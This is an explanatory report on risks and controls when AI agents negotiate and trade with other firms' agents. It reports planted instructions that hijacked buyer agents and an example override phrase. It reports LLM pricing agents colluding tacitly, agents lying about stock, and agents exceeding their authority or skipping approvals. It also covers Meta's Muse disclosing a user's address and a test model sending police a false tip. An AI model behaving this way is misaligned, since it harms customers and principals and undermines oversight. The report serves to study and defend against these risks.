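Taking the first offer harms a customer only if a later one would have been better. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that early offers from poorly matched businesses were part of the reason. A roaster that noticed its customers' agents taking the first offer could win orders by answering within a second, without improving its coffee or its prices.

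Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent to their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did work on GPT-4o and two small open models, which often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden instructions. Identity checks would not have helped, because a credential can prove which business wrote a description but not whether it won the award it claims.

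The researchers wrote the lies in that experiment, so it didn't test whether a seller's agent would come up with its own. Reid and colleagues describe several ways it might. An agent could misstate its position to get a better deal, as the roaster's agent may have done when it wrote that only five sacks of Colombian remained. It could also behave well for months and then cheat on the largest order, or discover a weakness in the other side's agent and keep exploiting it. The roaster's management might have promised fair dealing and know nothing about any of this, since the agent works out its tactics as it goes along. Reid and colleagues cite simulated trading and investment games in which agents bargained in bad faith.

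An agent can also make false statements without a motive. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic attributes this to the model playing the part of a person online. Nobody lost anything, but a buyer who receives a false statement about stock levels cannot tell whether it is a tactic or a similar invention.

### Sellers that stop competing

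Two sellers' agents can also both gain from a deal at the expense of customers who are not part of the conversation.

In a hypothetical town, two coffee roasters supply the cafés. Each sack costs them $250. Competition keeps the price at $300, so each roaster sells 100 sacks a week and makes $5,000. If both charged $330, the cafés would buy a little less, say 90 sacks a week from each, and each roaster would make $7,200. Either could then cut its price to $320, take some of the other's customers, sell 130 sacks and make $9,100. But if the other retaliated and both ended up back at $300, the roaster that cut its price first would have gained $1,900 once and would lose $2,200 every week after that, compared with staying at $330.

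A pricing agent told to maximise long-run profit can learn from past prices to keep its own prices high, and its rival can learn to do the same, without the two exchanging any messages. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first tested this in late 2023 with two GPT-4 agents. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 rounds. After every round it saw both prices, but only its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to make as much profit as possible in the long run, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being a program. Across 42 runs, prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price.

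Small differences in the prompt's wording affected prices. Half the runs used a prompt that repeated that profit was important, and the other half used one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The first prompt led to higher prices, with profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have made.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price. It chose a substantially higher one. The agents' written worries about retaliation therefore helped cause the high prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, so better models have not solved the problem.

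Later work extended the finding and found limits to it. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), simulated firms that sold several products divided the market between them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues asked whether high prices survive when the sellers' agents differ, as they would in practice. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and called an agent patient if its prompt told it to care about future profits.

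| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% if the algorithm has stopped learning, 8% if it continues |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
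| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, as did adding a fourth and fifth competitor. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This is reassuring for a market with many sellers and varied software, but less so for a town with two or three roasters, especially if they buy their agents from the same vendor.

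Five sellers may not always be enough either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms running GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and the market set the price. The four largest, which together had 95% of the market, produced less than they would have under competition, which kept the price up. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in what the firms control and in how unequal the firms are, but they do mean that no single number of competitors can be assumed safe in every market.

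*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a market where high prices should be especially hard to sustain. Two firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one, so theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round still kept prices high. Other agents saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds. When two of these competed, prices fell towards cost.

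An auditor who read only the prompt and checked the model's name would therefore miss much of what determines the outcome, as Bichler and colleagues conclude. They avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law and their agents had not necessarily broken that law.

A firm might even make collusion worse by improving its agent. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically refined prompts made collusive pricing more stable, and the behaviour carried over to simulated markets that were not used in the refinement. Companies routinely tune software for better results, and the team tuning an agent will see higher earnings as an improvement.

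### Why nobody inside the firm complains

Most of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe hurt the company that runs the agent, but they point out that collusion usually benefits it. In the two-roaster example, each roaster makes $2,200 more a week. The cafés pay $30 more for each of 180 sacks, or $5,400 in all, and go without another 20 they would have bought at the old price.

Nothing here would alert the security team at either roaster. Security teams look for intruders, losses and broken rules, but each agent has stayed within its permissions and beaten its profit target. A manager who suspected why profits had risen would have to give up the extra profit to fix the problem. The cafés have a motive to complain, but they see only two verified suppliers charging similar prices, as they would if green coffee had become more expensive.

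Companies cannot count on ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Department of Justice, who told antitrust lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company can instruct its agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to include it.

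### From simulated markets to real prices

Simulations are good at establishing causes. Fish and colleagues could rerun a market with one sentence changed, which nobody can do with a real market. Simulations are much worse at predicting how often something will happen, because the answer depends on choices the researchers made. Gomaa and colleagues made every outside agent hostile. In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, agents did not learn from earlier dealings, so lying to customers could not damage a restaurant's reputation. In real markets, buyers can remember a bad supplier and managers can override a price.

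Companies have begun to use the pricing technology that the simulations describe. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and so has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. But Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced public data at scale. There is no field study yet of whether language model agents raise prices.

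The closest real-world evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after they adopted algorithmic pricing. Keppo and colleagues report from the same research that margins increased only where all the local competitors had adopted it. The algorithms were not language models, so the figure can't be applied directly to agents, but it comes from real sales, and the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate with each other.

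## What can one company or one user still control alone?

The café chain cannot inspect or repair the roaster's agent, but it decides what its own agent may read, send, spend and agree to. The controls below need no cooperation from the other side. They protect the company that applies them, so they do little for the customers of two sellers whose agents have stopped competing.

These controls also depend on the agent being unable to bypass them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, concludes that controls on data crossing between principals are strongest when the relevant traffic passes through them. If the chain's buying agent can also send email from an employee's laptop, a filter at the gateway protects very little.

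### Fewer tools

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. A program between the model and its tools enforces this by checking each call against a list of permitted tools and values and blocking any call that doesn't match. Progent, one of the defences that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reviews, enforces policies of this kind. The chain could give its buying agent one tool for requesting quotes and another for placing orders, and limit delivery addresses to its own cafés. An attacker who took over the agent could still order too much coffee, but couldn't have it delivered elsewhere. An agent with no tool for opening new connections also can't follow a seller from the marketplace to Telegram.

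A company can also make its agent safer through the design of each tool. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) describes a failure at Meta, whose AI support assistant would send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the requester supplied. Hylak guesses that the assistant's tool took an account and an address as separate inputs. A safer tool would take only the address and look up the matching account itself. The model could not then send one person's reset link to another, however persuasive the requester was.

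Least privilege makes an agent less flexible. If a café closes for repairs and the chain wants its beans delivered to a warehouse for a week, an employee has to arrange it because the agent can't.

### Reading what the other side sends

The buying agent has to read the roaster's messages to bargain. The usual rule is to treat everything a counterparty sends as untrusted data, so the agent may learn a price from a message but never follow instructions in it. Language models do not follow this rule reliably. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) as negotiators for consumers. When the counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases. When one such message, disguised as an automated compliance check, asked for the customer's passport number and home address, Google's Gemma-4-12B supplied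 both.

One remedy is to split the agent in two. In the CaMeL design, one part plans and has the privileges, while a quarantined part processes untrusted data. The quarantined part can report that the price is $305 but can't start a payment. This suits tasks where the plan is settled before the agent reads any untrusted data, such as paying an invoice. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, object that an agent dealing with another agent has to change its plan in response to what the other writes.

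Their own solution is a fixed message format that the receiving side imposes. For each kind of task, the format lists the permitted fields and values, such as a number for the price per night and "standard", "deluxe" or "suite" for the room. A language model translates each incoming message into these fields. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes whatever the format does not allow. Names are the only free text allowed, and the program replaces them with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". An attacker might fool the translating model, but the checking program doesn't interpret language, so instructions hidden in a message can't change how it works.

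The chain could use the firewall without the roaster's agreement, and the roaster could keep writing ordinary prose. The buying agent would receive the roaster's offer of a substitute coffee as a product, a quantity, a price and perhaps an expiry time. But the claim that only five sacks of Colombian remained would also get through, because five is a valid number. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a false offer may be harder to doubt once the firewall has removed the sales talk around it.

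Fixed formats work best where someone can list most of what the parties need to say, as in travel, insurance or coffee. In open-ended work, most of the useful content would be free text, which the format removes.

### Keeping secrets in

A company can keep one supplier's information from reaching another by giving its agent a separate working memory for each counterparty, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The conversation with one roaster then can't reveal what another offered, and an instruction planted by the first can't influence dealings with the second. But the agent can no longer use one quote to bargain down another. The chain could recover most of that advantage by having a program pass along a single number, the best price so far. Reid and colleagues give no test results for separate memories, which also don't protect the chain's own secrets when a roaster asks about them.

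Reid and colleagues suggest scanning outgoing messages for data that the agent must not share. They also describe a stricter method in which the agent works with placeholders, and a separate program inserts the real customer number or date of birth only if the recipient is authorised to have it. Placeholders work for data that the agent only has to pass on, but a top price is harder to hide this way because the agent needs some figure to bargain with.

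Abdelnabi and colleagues use a second firewall to filter outbound data, making personal details less specific before the assistant sees them. A home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so an attacker cannot influence it. A language model wrote the filter's rules by comparing ordinary conversations with attacks.

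Both firewalls were tested on the 864 attacks from the earlier experiment with travel, property and insurance agents. Across all three domains, the success rate of attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2%, and that of manipulation attempts fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. Each firewall was also tested separately on travel tasks.

| Protection for GPT-5 on travel tasks | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation |
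|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| Less specific personal data only | 29% | 31% |
| Fixed message format only | 21% | 1% |
| Both | 8% | 3% |

The fixed format also prevented many leaks, because it has no field that could carry a request for prescription details. The firewalls did little harm to usefulness. During the privacy attacks, GPT-5 completed 96% of the required parts of the travel plan with both firewalls and 97% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 91% to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 83% to 96%. Each firewall adds one model call per turn.

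These conditions were favourable because the rules came partly from attacks in the same benchmark, which the two lead researchers had helped to build. The protection did carry over to simulated users whose conversations were not used to develop the rules. With these users, 9% of privacy attacks against GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 6% with the others.

Most of the remaining leaks involved the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact sum when a range would have been enough. About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation was upselling, mostly in insurance, where an add-on the customer doesn't need is still a valid product. Several vague facts, such as a region, family composition and an allergy, may also identify someone when combined.

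A simpler filter that either passes an item whole or blocks it did much worse than the two firewalls. In a comparison on two users' travel tasks, 67% of privacy attacks got past the filter, while 5.5% got past the firewalls. This kind of filter fails when the other side legitimately needs a rough version of the information.

Bargaining limits need separate protection, because revealing one can wipe out the principal's entire gain. In Liu's tests, a simple scripted negotiator captured 70% of the available gain on average, but nothing once Liu added a sentence stating its limit. In another test, a Gemma agent requested a $165 credit from an internet provider, mentioned that it would accept $145, and got $145. Liu's counterparty is a script that always exploits such a slip, which current language models often fail to do. The chain can reduce the damage by giving its agent a target price and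 keeping the true limit in the gateway, though this requires an extra approval when the target proves too low.

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. If the buying agent bids $290, $300, $305 and $307.50 for a sack, each increase is half the one before, and the roaster can guess that the bids will stop at about $310. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) tested making an agent's concessions partly random. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made opponents 43% to 50% less accurate at inferring private limits, while the success rate stayed above 90%.

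### What a spending cap covers

Suppose the chain has a second agent that buys milk, cups and cleaning supplies. It is allowed to make up to 40 deals a day, each worth up to $500. If an attacker takes control of it and none of the goods arrive, the chain can lose 40 × $500 = $20,000 a day. A daily cap of $5,000 limits the loss to that amount, because the gateway blocks every order after the tenth at $500.

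| Limits the gateway enforces | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss if nobody notices for three days |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per deal | No limit | No limit |
| $500 per deal, 40 deals a day | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $500 per deal, 40 deals and $5,000 a day | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The first row matters if 40 is only the usual number of deals and not an enforced limit, because a hijacked agent could then make 400. If the gateway resets the spending cap at midnight, the agent can spend $5,000 at 23:55 and another $5,000 ten minutes later, so a rolling 24-hour total is safer. The cap can also block legitimate orders. If the agent normally spends $4,000 a day, a rush before a public holiday could hit the cap and leave the cafés without milk.

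Spending caps count only payments, so they don't stop an agent from revealing the most the chain would pay or promising to buy from only one roaster. A two-year cleaning contract at $450 a month would pass a $500 limit if only the first payment were checked, but it would commit the chain to $10,800. The gateway can catch the contract if it counts the full commitment, and it can reject unusual terms if they arrive in fixed fields. The roaster needs different limits for its selling agent, such as a minimum price and a ceiling on refunds, because a spending cap wouldn't stop the agent from selling coffee at half price.

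Human approval can cover what the caps miss. The gateway holds any large purchase, unusual term or disclosure of sensitive data until an employee approves it. The gateway should enforce this because instructing the model to ask was unreliable in Liu's tests. Models were told to ask before accepting certain offers or sharing protected documents, but they went ahead without asking in 2% to 23% of negotiations. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu added a check in code, which stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals. The share of negotiations that the model handled correctly overall did not rise significantly, because the check didn't cover messages and the model kept revealing secrets. A stricter prompt reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

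If eight of the 40 daily deals need approval and each takes five minutes, someone spends 40 minutes a day on approvals, and some offers expire in the meantime. A seller who guesses the approval threshold can split a large order into small ones, so the gateway should add up orders from the same counterparty. The employee should also see the counterparty's actual offer instead of the agent's summary, because some of Liu's models asked for approval of an amount that nobody had offered. One model did this in 27% of negotiations, and the other 16 did it in at most 7%.

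### Rehearsals

A company can find many of these weaknesses before release by running its agent against simulated counterparties. Reid and colleagues recommend using a range of plausible opponents and making the conversations as long as real ones. They also suggest having people play the part of the agent's own model and try to break out of its restrictions, to check whether those restrictions would hold if an attacker fully controlled the model.

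Such tests can show a company which tactics its agent handles worst. Liu's benchmark, for example, repeats each situation with seven tactics. With a cooperative counterparty, the models handled 38% of negotiations correctly on average, meaning they reached the right outcome without exceeding their authority or revealing a secret. Very low opening offers reduced this to 30%, stonewalling to 29% and planted instructions to 25%. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. A company with similar results would work on planted instructions before pressure from sellers.

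The company also has to check whether each agreement meets its agent's duties to the principal. In Liu's tests, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of these duties, and a company that counted only closed deals would have recorded those agreements as successes.

Rehearsals take engineering time but don't restrict the agent once it is in use. However, a real counterparty may try something nobody simulated. Results for one model are also a poor guide to how another will perform. Of the models Liu tested, the best handled 75% of negotiations correctly and the worst 6%. Liu did not test the leading commercial models.

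### A narrow agent or a general one

Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for an agent that deals with strangers. The narrow design has few tools, a limited goal and standard procedures. It suits jobs such as answering routine questions or helping customers choose from a catalogue, as the Buddy agent at the hardware chain Bunnings does. The general-purpose design can handle requests nobody foresaw, but it needs shared infrastructure for checking who it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues advise that, where there are no common rules, an agent should treat any counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

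The narrow agent is the better choice for buying coffee, because products, quantities, prices and dates cover nearly everything the two sides need to exchange. It would be little help in working out with a manufacturer why the espresso machines keep failing. For that, the chain could use a general-purpose agent with access to the repair records but not to money or price limits. The chain could also combine the two designs, with a general-purpose agent planning purchases internally, a narrow one talking to the roasters, and only checked fields passing between the two agents.

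Hylak favours a similar separation for personal agents, and thinks one that knows about someone's mental health should not even be able to message a co-worker. But he doubts that fixed permissions will be enough once agents talk to each other. His roommate's agent should be able to ask whether he has recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the same order history, so a rule about which tools an agent may use cannot allow one and block the other. Hylak expects models will have to learn social conventions instead. Abdelnabi and colleagues' results suggest that code can do more than he thinks, at least for predictable tasks, because a fixed format can include a field for household supplies and none for embarrassing purchases. Hylak is probably right about conversation between friends, because nobody could list the necessary fields in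 advance.

### Users without a security team

Individual users need the same protections, but hardly any of them can build a gateway, so they depend on the settings and defaults their vendor offers. They also get less attention from researchers. Reid and colleagues, for example, do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

On 19 September 2026, a user of the personal agent Instinct posted that he had told it to ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Hylak reproduces the post, which doesn't mention whether the sister's agent handed over the code. Nothing else supports the story, so it is weak evidence of a leak. Neither sibling can control the other's agent, but Instinct runs both and could require the owner's approval before either one sends a password. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may use customers' information to complete tasks, which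 "may include engaging third parties on your behalf".

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a more serious case, documented by the Associated Press. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

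The buyer was apparently a person, not an agent, but the same controls were missing. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. A company could have enforced the minimum price in code and withheld the address until somebody approved the sale. Robb had no way to add either control himself, and he later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that withdrawing access does not take back data the agent has already seen.

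Experts therefore mostly advise people to share less with agents. In October, Bank of America told customers to stop giving agents their banking passwords, as Collins (2026) reports in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. Hed Kovetz, a security expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. The advice is sound, but following it makes agents less useful. Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's head of security, explains in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes agents productive also endangers their users.

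A prepaid card with $100 on it caps spending even if the agent ignores its instructions, and a separate email account for shopping gives the agent less to reveal. Makers of operating systems can also help. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls on what agents can reach on a Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. A magazine columnist had reported that Muse read his message notifications without his permission, although Meta says this access is opt-in.

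People who don't use agents have even less control. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech notes that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads messages from that person's friends and family, whether or not they agreed.

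## How are failures across companies traced, reversed and paid for?

Some mistakes will get past both firms' controls. Suppose the café chain's purchasing manager asks the buying agent for 14 sacks of Colombian coffee at $310 each, and 40 arrive. The invoice is for $12,400 instead of $4,340. The chain had put its $5,000 limit in the agent's prompt but not yet in the gateway. The two firms have to find out how 14 became 40, then decide what happens to the extra coffee and who pays the $8,060 difference.

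Several mistakes could have led to the same delivery. The buying agent may have ordered 40 sacks. It may have ordered 14, and the roaster's selling agent entered 40 in the order book. Or the two agents may have agreed on one record and read it differently, as with the 18 bags and 18 crates. Each mistake has a different legal result, so who pays depends on what the firms can prove.

### Two logs of one order

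Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for separate company logs that nobody can join together. Part of the difficulty is that companies record the same order differently. It may be number 7034 at the chain that placed it and 88121 at the roaster, with timestamps from clocks that differ by a few minutes. An employee can match one such order by hand in an afternoon, but not thousands of them, and not after the roaster's agent has handed the delivery to a freight company's agent that uses a third set of numbers.

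The roaster may also want to keep its log private, since it could include the names of other customers who wanted the same beans. Ko and colleagues add that contracts, privacy rules or other regulation may forbid a firm from sharing its full logs even if it wants to.

In their hypothetical example, a compromised purchasing agent at one firm sends routine orders to an inventory agent at another. It writes a unit price sometimes as 12.45 and sometimes as 12.450. The extra zero signals the inventory agent to overstate how much safety stock it needs, which brings more business to a third company. Every message passes the format check. An auditor at the first firm sees some untidy prices, and an auditor at the second sees some cautious forecasts. Someone would need both firms' records to notice that the extra zeros coincide with the cautious forecasts.

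Even complete logs would not explain everything. Ko and colleagues point out that once a model has processed a piece of data, the data no longer has a label showing where it came from. The roaster's log might show that its agent read the chain's order, a stock report and last year's sales before it wrote 40, but not which of them produced the number. Existing methods can only partly trace a model's output back to its inputs. The firms may therefore learn whose agent introduced the error, as the dispute requires, without learning why it did so, which an engineer needs to know to prevent the next one.

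### Joining the records

Reid and colleagues propose that each firm keep its own part of the record and that the firms agree on how to fit the parts together. The simplest element is a shared transaction identifier. The buying agent creates one when it opens the negotiation, and both firms attach it to every later message, tool call and warehouse instruction, including those sent to the freight company. Anyone investigating the 40 sacks can then ask all three firms for their entries under that identifier. Reid and colleagues also suggest taint tracing, in which each piece of data is tagged with its origin and keeps the tag through every step. Because a model combines its inputs, a tag can usually show only that a certain document was among them.

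Next, each firm signs its records with its secret key. Reid and colleagues note that a signature commits the firm to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. If the roaster signs an entry saying it received an order for 40 sacks, the entry is still only the roaster's claim. An order for 40 sacks that bears the chain's signature is much better evidence, because the roaster could not have produced it. The firms should therefore sign the messages they exchange as well as their own logs, and return a signed receipt for each message.

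| What the firms dispute | What signatures can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chain ordered 14 or 40 | The number in the order the chain signed | Whether someone had stolen the chain's key |
| Whether an attacker had manipulated the buying agent | That the order came from the chain's system | What the agent had read before it ordered |
| Whether the roaster really had only five sacks left | That the roaster stated this | How many sacks were in the warehouse |
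| Whether "18" meant bags or crates | That both firms accepted the same record | What either of them meant by it |
| Whether the coffee arrived | That the roaster recorded a dispatch | Whether the lorry reached the café |

A signed statement can still be useful when it turns out to be false. If the roaster signed a statement that five sacks remained, and its signed stock record for the same minute lists 60, the roaster can't explain the discrepancy by claiming that one of the documents was forged.

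A firm can also vouch only for what it has seen. Ko and colleagues imagine a patient who sends encrypted scans through several companies' medical agents, which process them without being able to read them. The patient decrypts the resulting prescription, changes the dose and takes it to a pharmacy. No company saw the prescription in readable form, so none could have signed it, and the pharmacy has no proof of its original contents.

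The last element is a shared log that reveals any alteration. One standard way to build it is to include in each entry a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry. If the roaster later changes entry 57, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58, and correcting entry 58 creates the same mismatch with entry 59. The roaster could recalculate all the later entries, but the chain keeps its own copy of the latest hash and would notice the difference.

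Each firm can post only hashes of its records to the log, keep the full text private, and reveal it if a dispute arises so the other firm can check it against the hash. A competitor could still work out a hashed price by guessing. There are only 100,000 possible prices between one cent and $1,000, so it could hash them all in moments and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

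This kind of log would help with a known order, like the one for 40 sacks. It would not have exposed the signal in the decimal places, because nobody can look for patterns in hashes. It also can't reveal a step that a firm never recorded. Signed receipts make a missing message obvious, but only the roaster knows whether its agent consulted another system before writing 40. If the roaster deletes its detailed logs after 90 days, anyone investigating a dispute in the fourth month will have a hash but nothing to compare it to.

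Reid and colleagues report no trial of the whole arrangement. They take the idea of a shared, trusted log from AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC-1 discusses such a log for several parties within one organisation, and Reid and colleagues argue that it would extend to several organisations. The cryptography is old and reliable, but it is harder to get competitors, or a large buyer and a small supplier, to adopt the same log and accept it as evidence.

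### A false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 shows what happens without these measures. A Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The tip went to a website form rather than an agent, so the incident is weak evidence of how two agents would behave towards each other. But it is a well-documented example of an agent acting on an outsider's system, in which each side held half of the evidence.

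The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to submit forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a form on the police department's site for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

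The police therefore had the tip but nothing to connect it with Anthropic, or even with software. Anthropic had a record of the test but did not notice the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. Most news reports say Anthropic told the department on 7 October, while Anthropic's account gives the 8th. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until then. They searched the site's records, found the submission, and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached them.

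The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay was in detecting it, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have saved nine days at most. A credential attached to the submission would have helped more, if the form could have accepted one. The ban on entering personal data was a sensible precaution, but it may be why the model left the contact fields empty, and without contact details the police had nobody to ask about the tip.

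Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that the company says had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right, but it was partly luck, since the tip went to spam and a detective could otherwise have spent days on it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

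Bot Mutiny also quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. His lab stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the incident supports it. The police could confirm that a tip had arrived and when, but they depended on Anthropic for everything else, including what the model had been told and what else it had done that night.

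### Taking back a deal

Nobody in Philadelphia had acted on the tip, so there was nothing to undo. A counterparty usually does act on an order. Within a minute of receiving the order for 40 sacks, the roaster's agent may have reserved the beans, turned away another customer and booked a lorry. By the afternoon the beans may have been roasted, and roasted coffee loses value every week. The chain can cancel its own purchase record without anyone's agreement, but to reverse the rest it needs the roaster's consent, a contract clause or a court.

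Shared data is harder to take back than delivered coffee. If the buying agent also sent the roaster a file with each café's sales figures, the roaster can delete the file and sign a statement saying so, but the chain can't check that no copy remains. Reid and colleagues add that the file may arrive without the obligations attached to it, such as customers' consent or a duty of confidentiality to somebody else. They recommend that firms work out beforehand which data they will share and how they will respond together to a leak.

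People also settle disputes much more slowly than agents make deals. Suppose two agents make 40 deals a day and an arbitrator takes 30 days to decide about one of them. In that time, the agents make another 1,200. If the same fault costs the chain $200 in one deal out of every hundred, the chain loses a further $2,400 during the wait, and each loss is too small to justify a lawyer's fee. A firm that finds such a fault should stop its own agent before arguing about the past deals.

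Mistakes are easiest to correct before anyone has acted on them. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before committing to them, so that the firms can review them and a program can check for differences. If each agent sends back "quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026", the messages will match even if the agents read the date differently. But if each has to work out the total weight and write the date in words, the buyer's agent will send "Saturday 7 March" and the supplier's "Friday 3 July", and even a simple program will stop the deal. The same check would catch an order for 40 sacks if the chain's gateway compared the stated total with the manager's request. It could also confirm that the agent's spending limit hasn't changed since the negotiation began.

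Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period, in which either principal can cancel before the transaction takes effect. This gives people time to intervene, but only if they are at work. A 24-hour period that starts at six on a Friday evening ends before anyone returns on Monday, so the firms should count business hours. The roaster also has to wait until the period ends before roasting and shipping, because otherwise a cancellation moves the loss from the chain to the roaster.

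Buyers can abuse cancellation rights. The buying agent could place the same order with three roasters, leave all three holding stock, and then cancel the two orders that turn out more expensive. If the market price fell by $10 a sack overnight, cancelling and reordering 40 sacks would save the chain $400, and an agent told to minimise costs may well discover this. The firms can limit the right to large or unusual orders, charge a fee, or allow cancellation only for a mistake that the canceller can document. Each of these measures protects the seller but makes a genuine mistake harder to undo.

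Large-scale reversal can work when everyone has accepted it in advance. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. The stock exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash. Their rules already let them cancel clearly erroneous trades, but they chose the 60% threshold only that evening, which annoyed traders whose losing trades fell just short of it.

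Reid and colleagues recommend that a contract between two firms name an arbitrator, the evidence that will count and the period for cancellation. They also want the contract to establish whose reading of a disputed term prevails. Without such a clause, each firm can truthfully say that its agent followed instructions. The chain and the roaster could also agree that a firm which fails to produce its signed record loses on the disputed point, which would give both a reason to keep good logs.

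### When two agents make a contract

If the contract doesn't address the issue, general law applies. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody at either firm was aware of it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review, which includes the buying agent. According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters anticipated programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition to them.

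An electronic agent in this sense is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results. A human agent, by contrast, has legal duties and can be sued for exceeding instructions. The outcome for the counterparty is often similar, though. A company that leads outsiders to believe an employee may place orders usually has to honour those orders, even if it had privately told the employee not to spend more than $5,000. A private limit in the buying agent's prompt probably won't protect the chain either, but a limit written into the credential might, because the roaster could have read it.

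The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addresses similar issues in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law is a template for national legislation, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. A contract is not invalid under the Model Law merely because no person reviewed what the systems did. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose.

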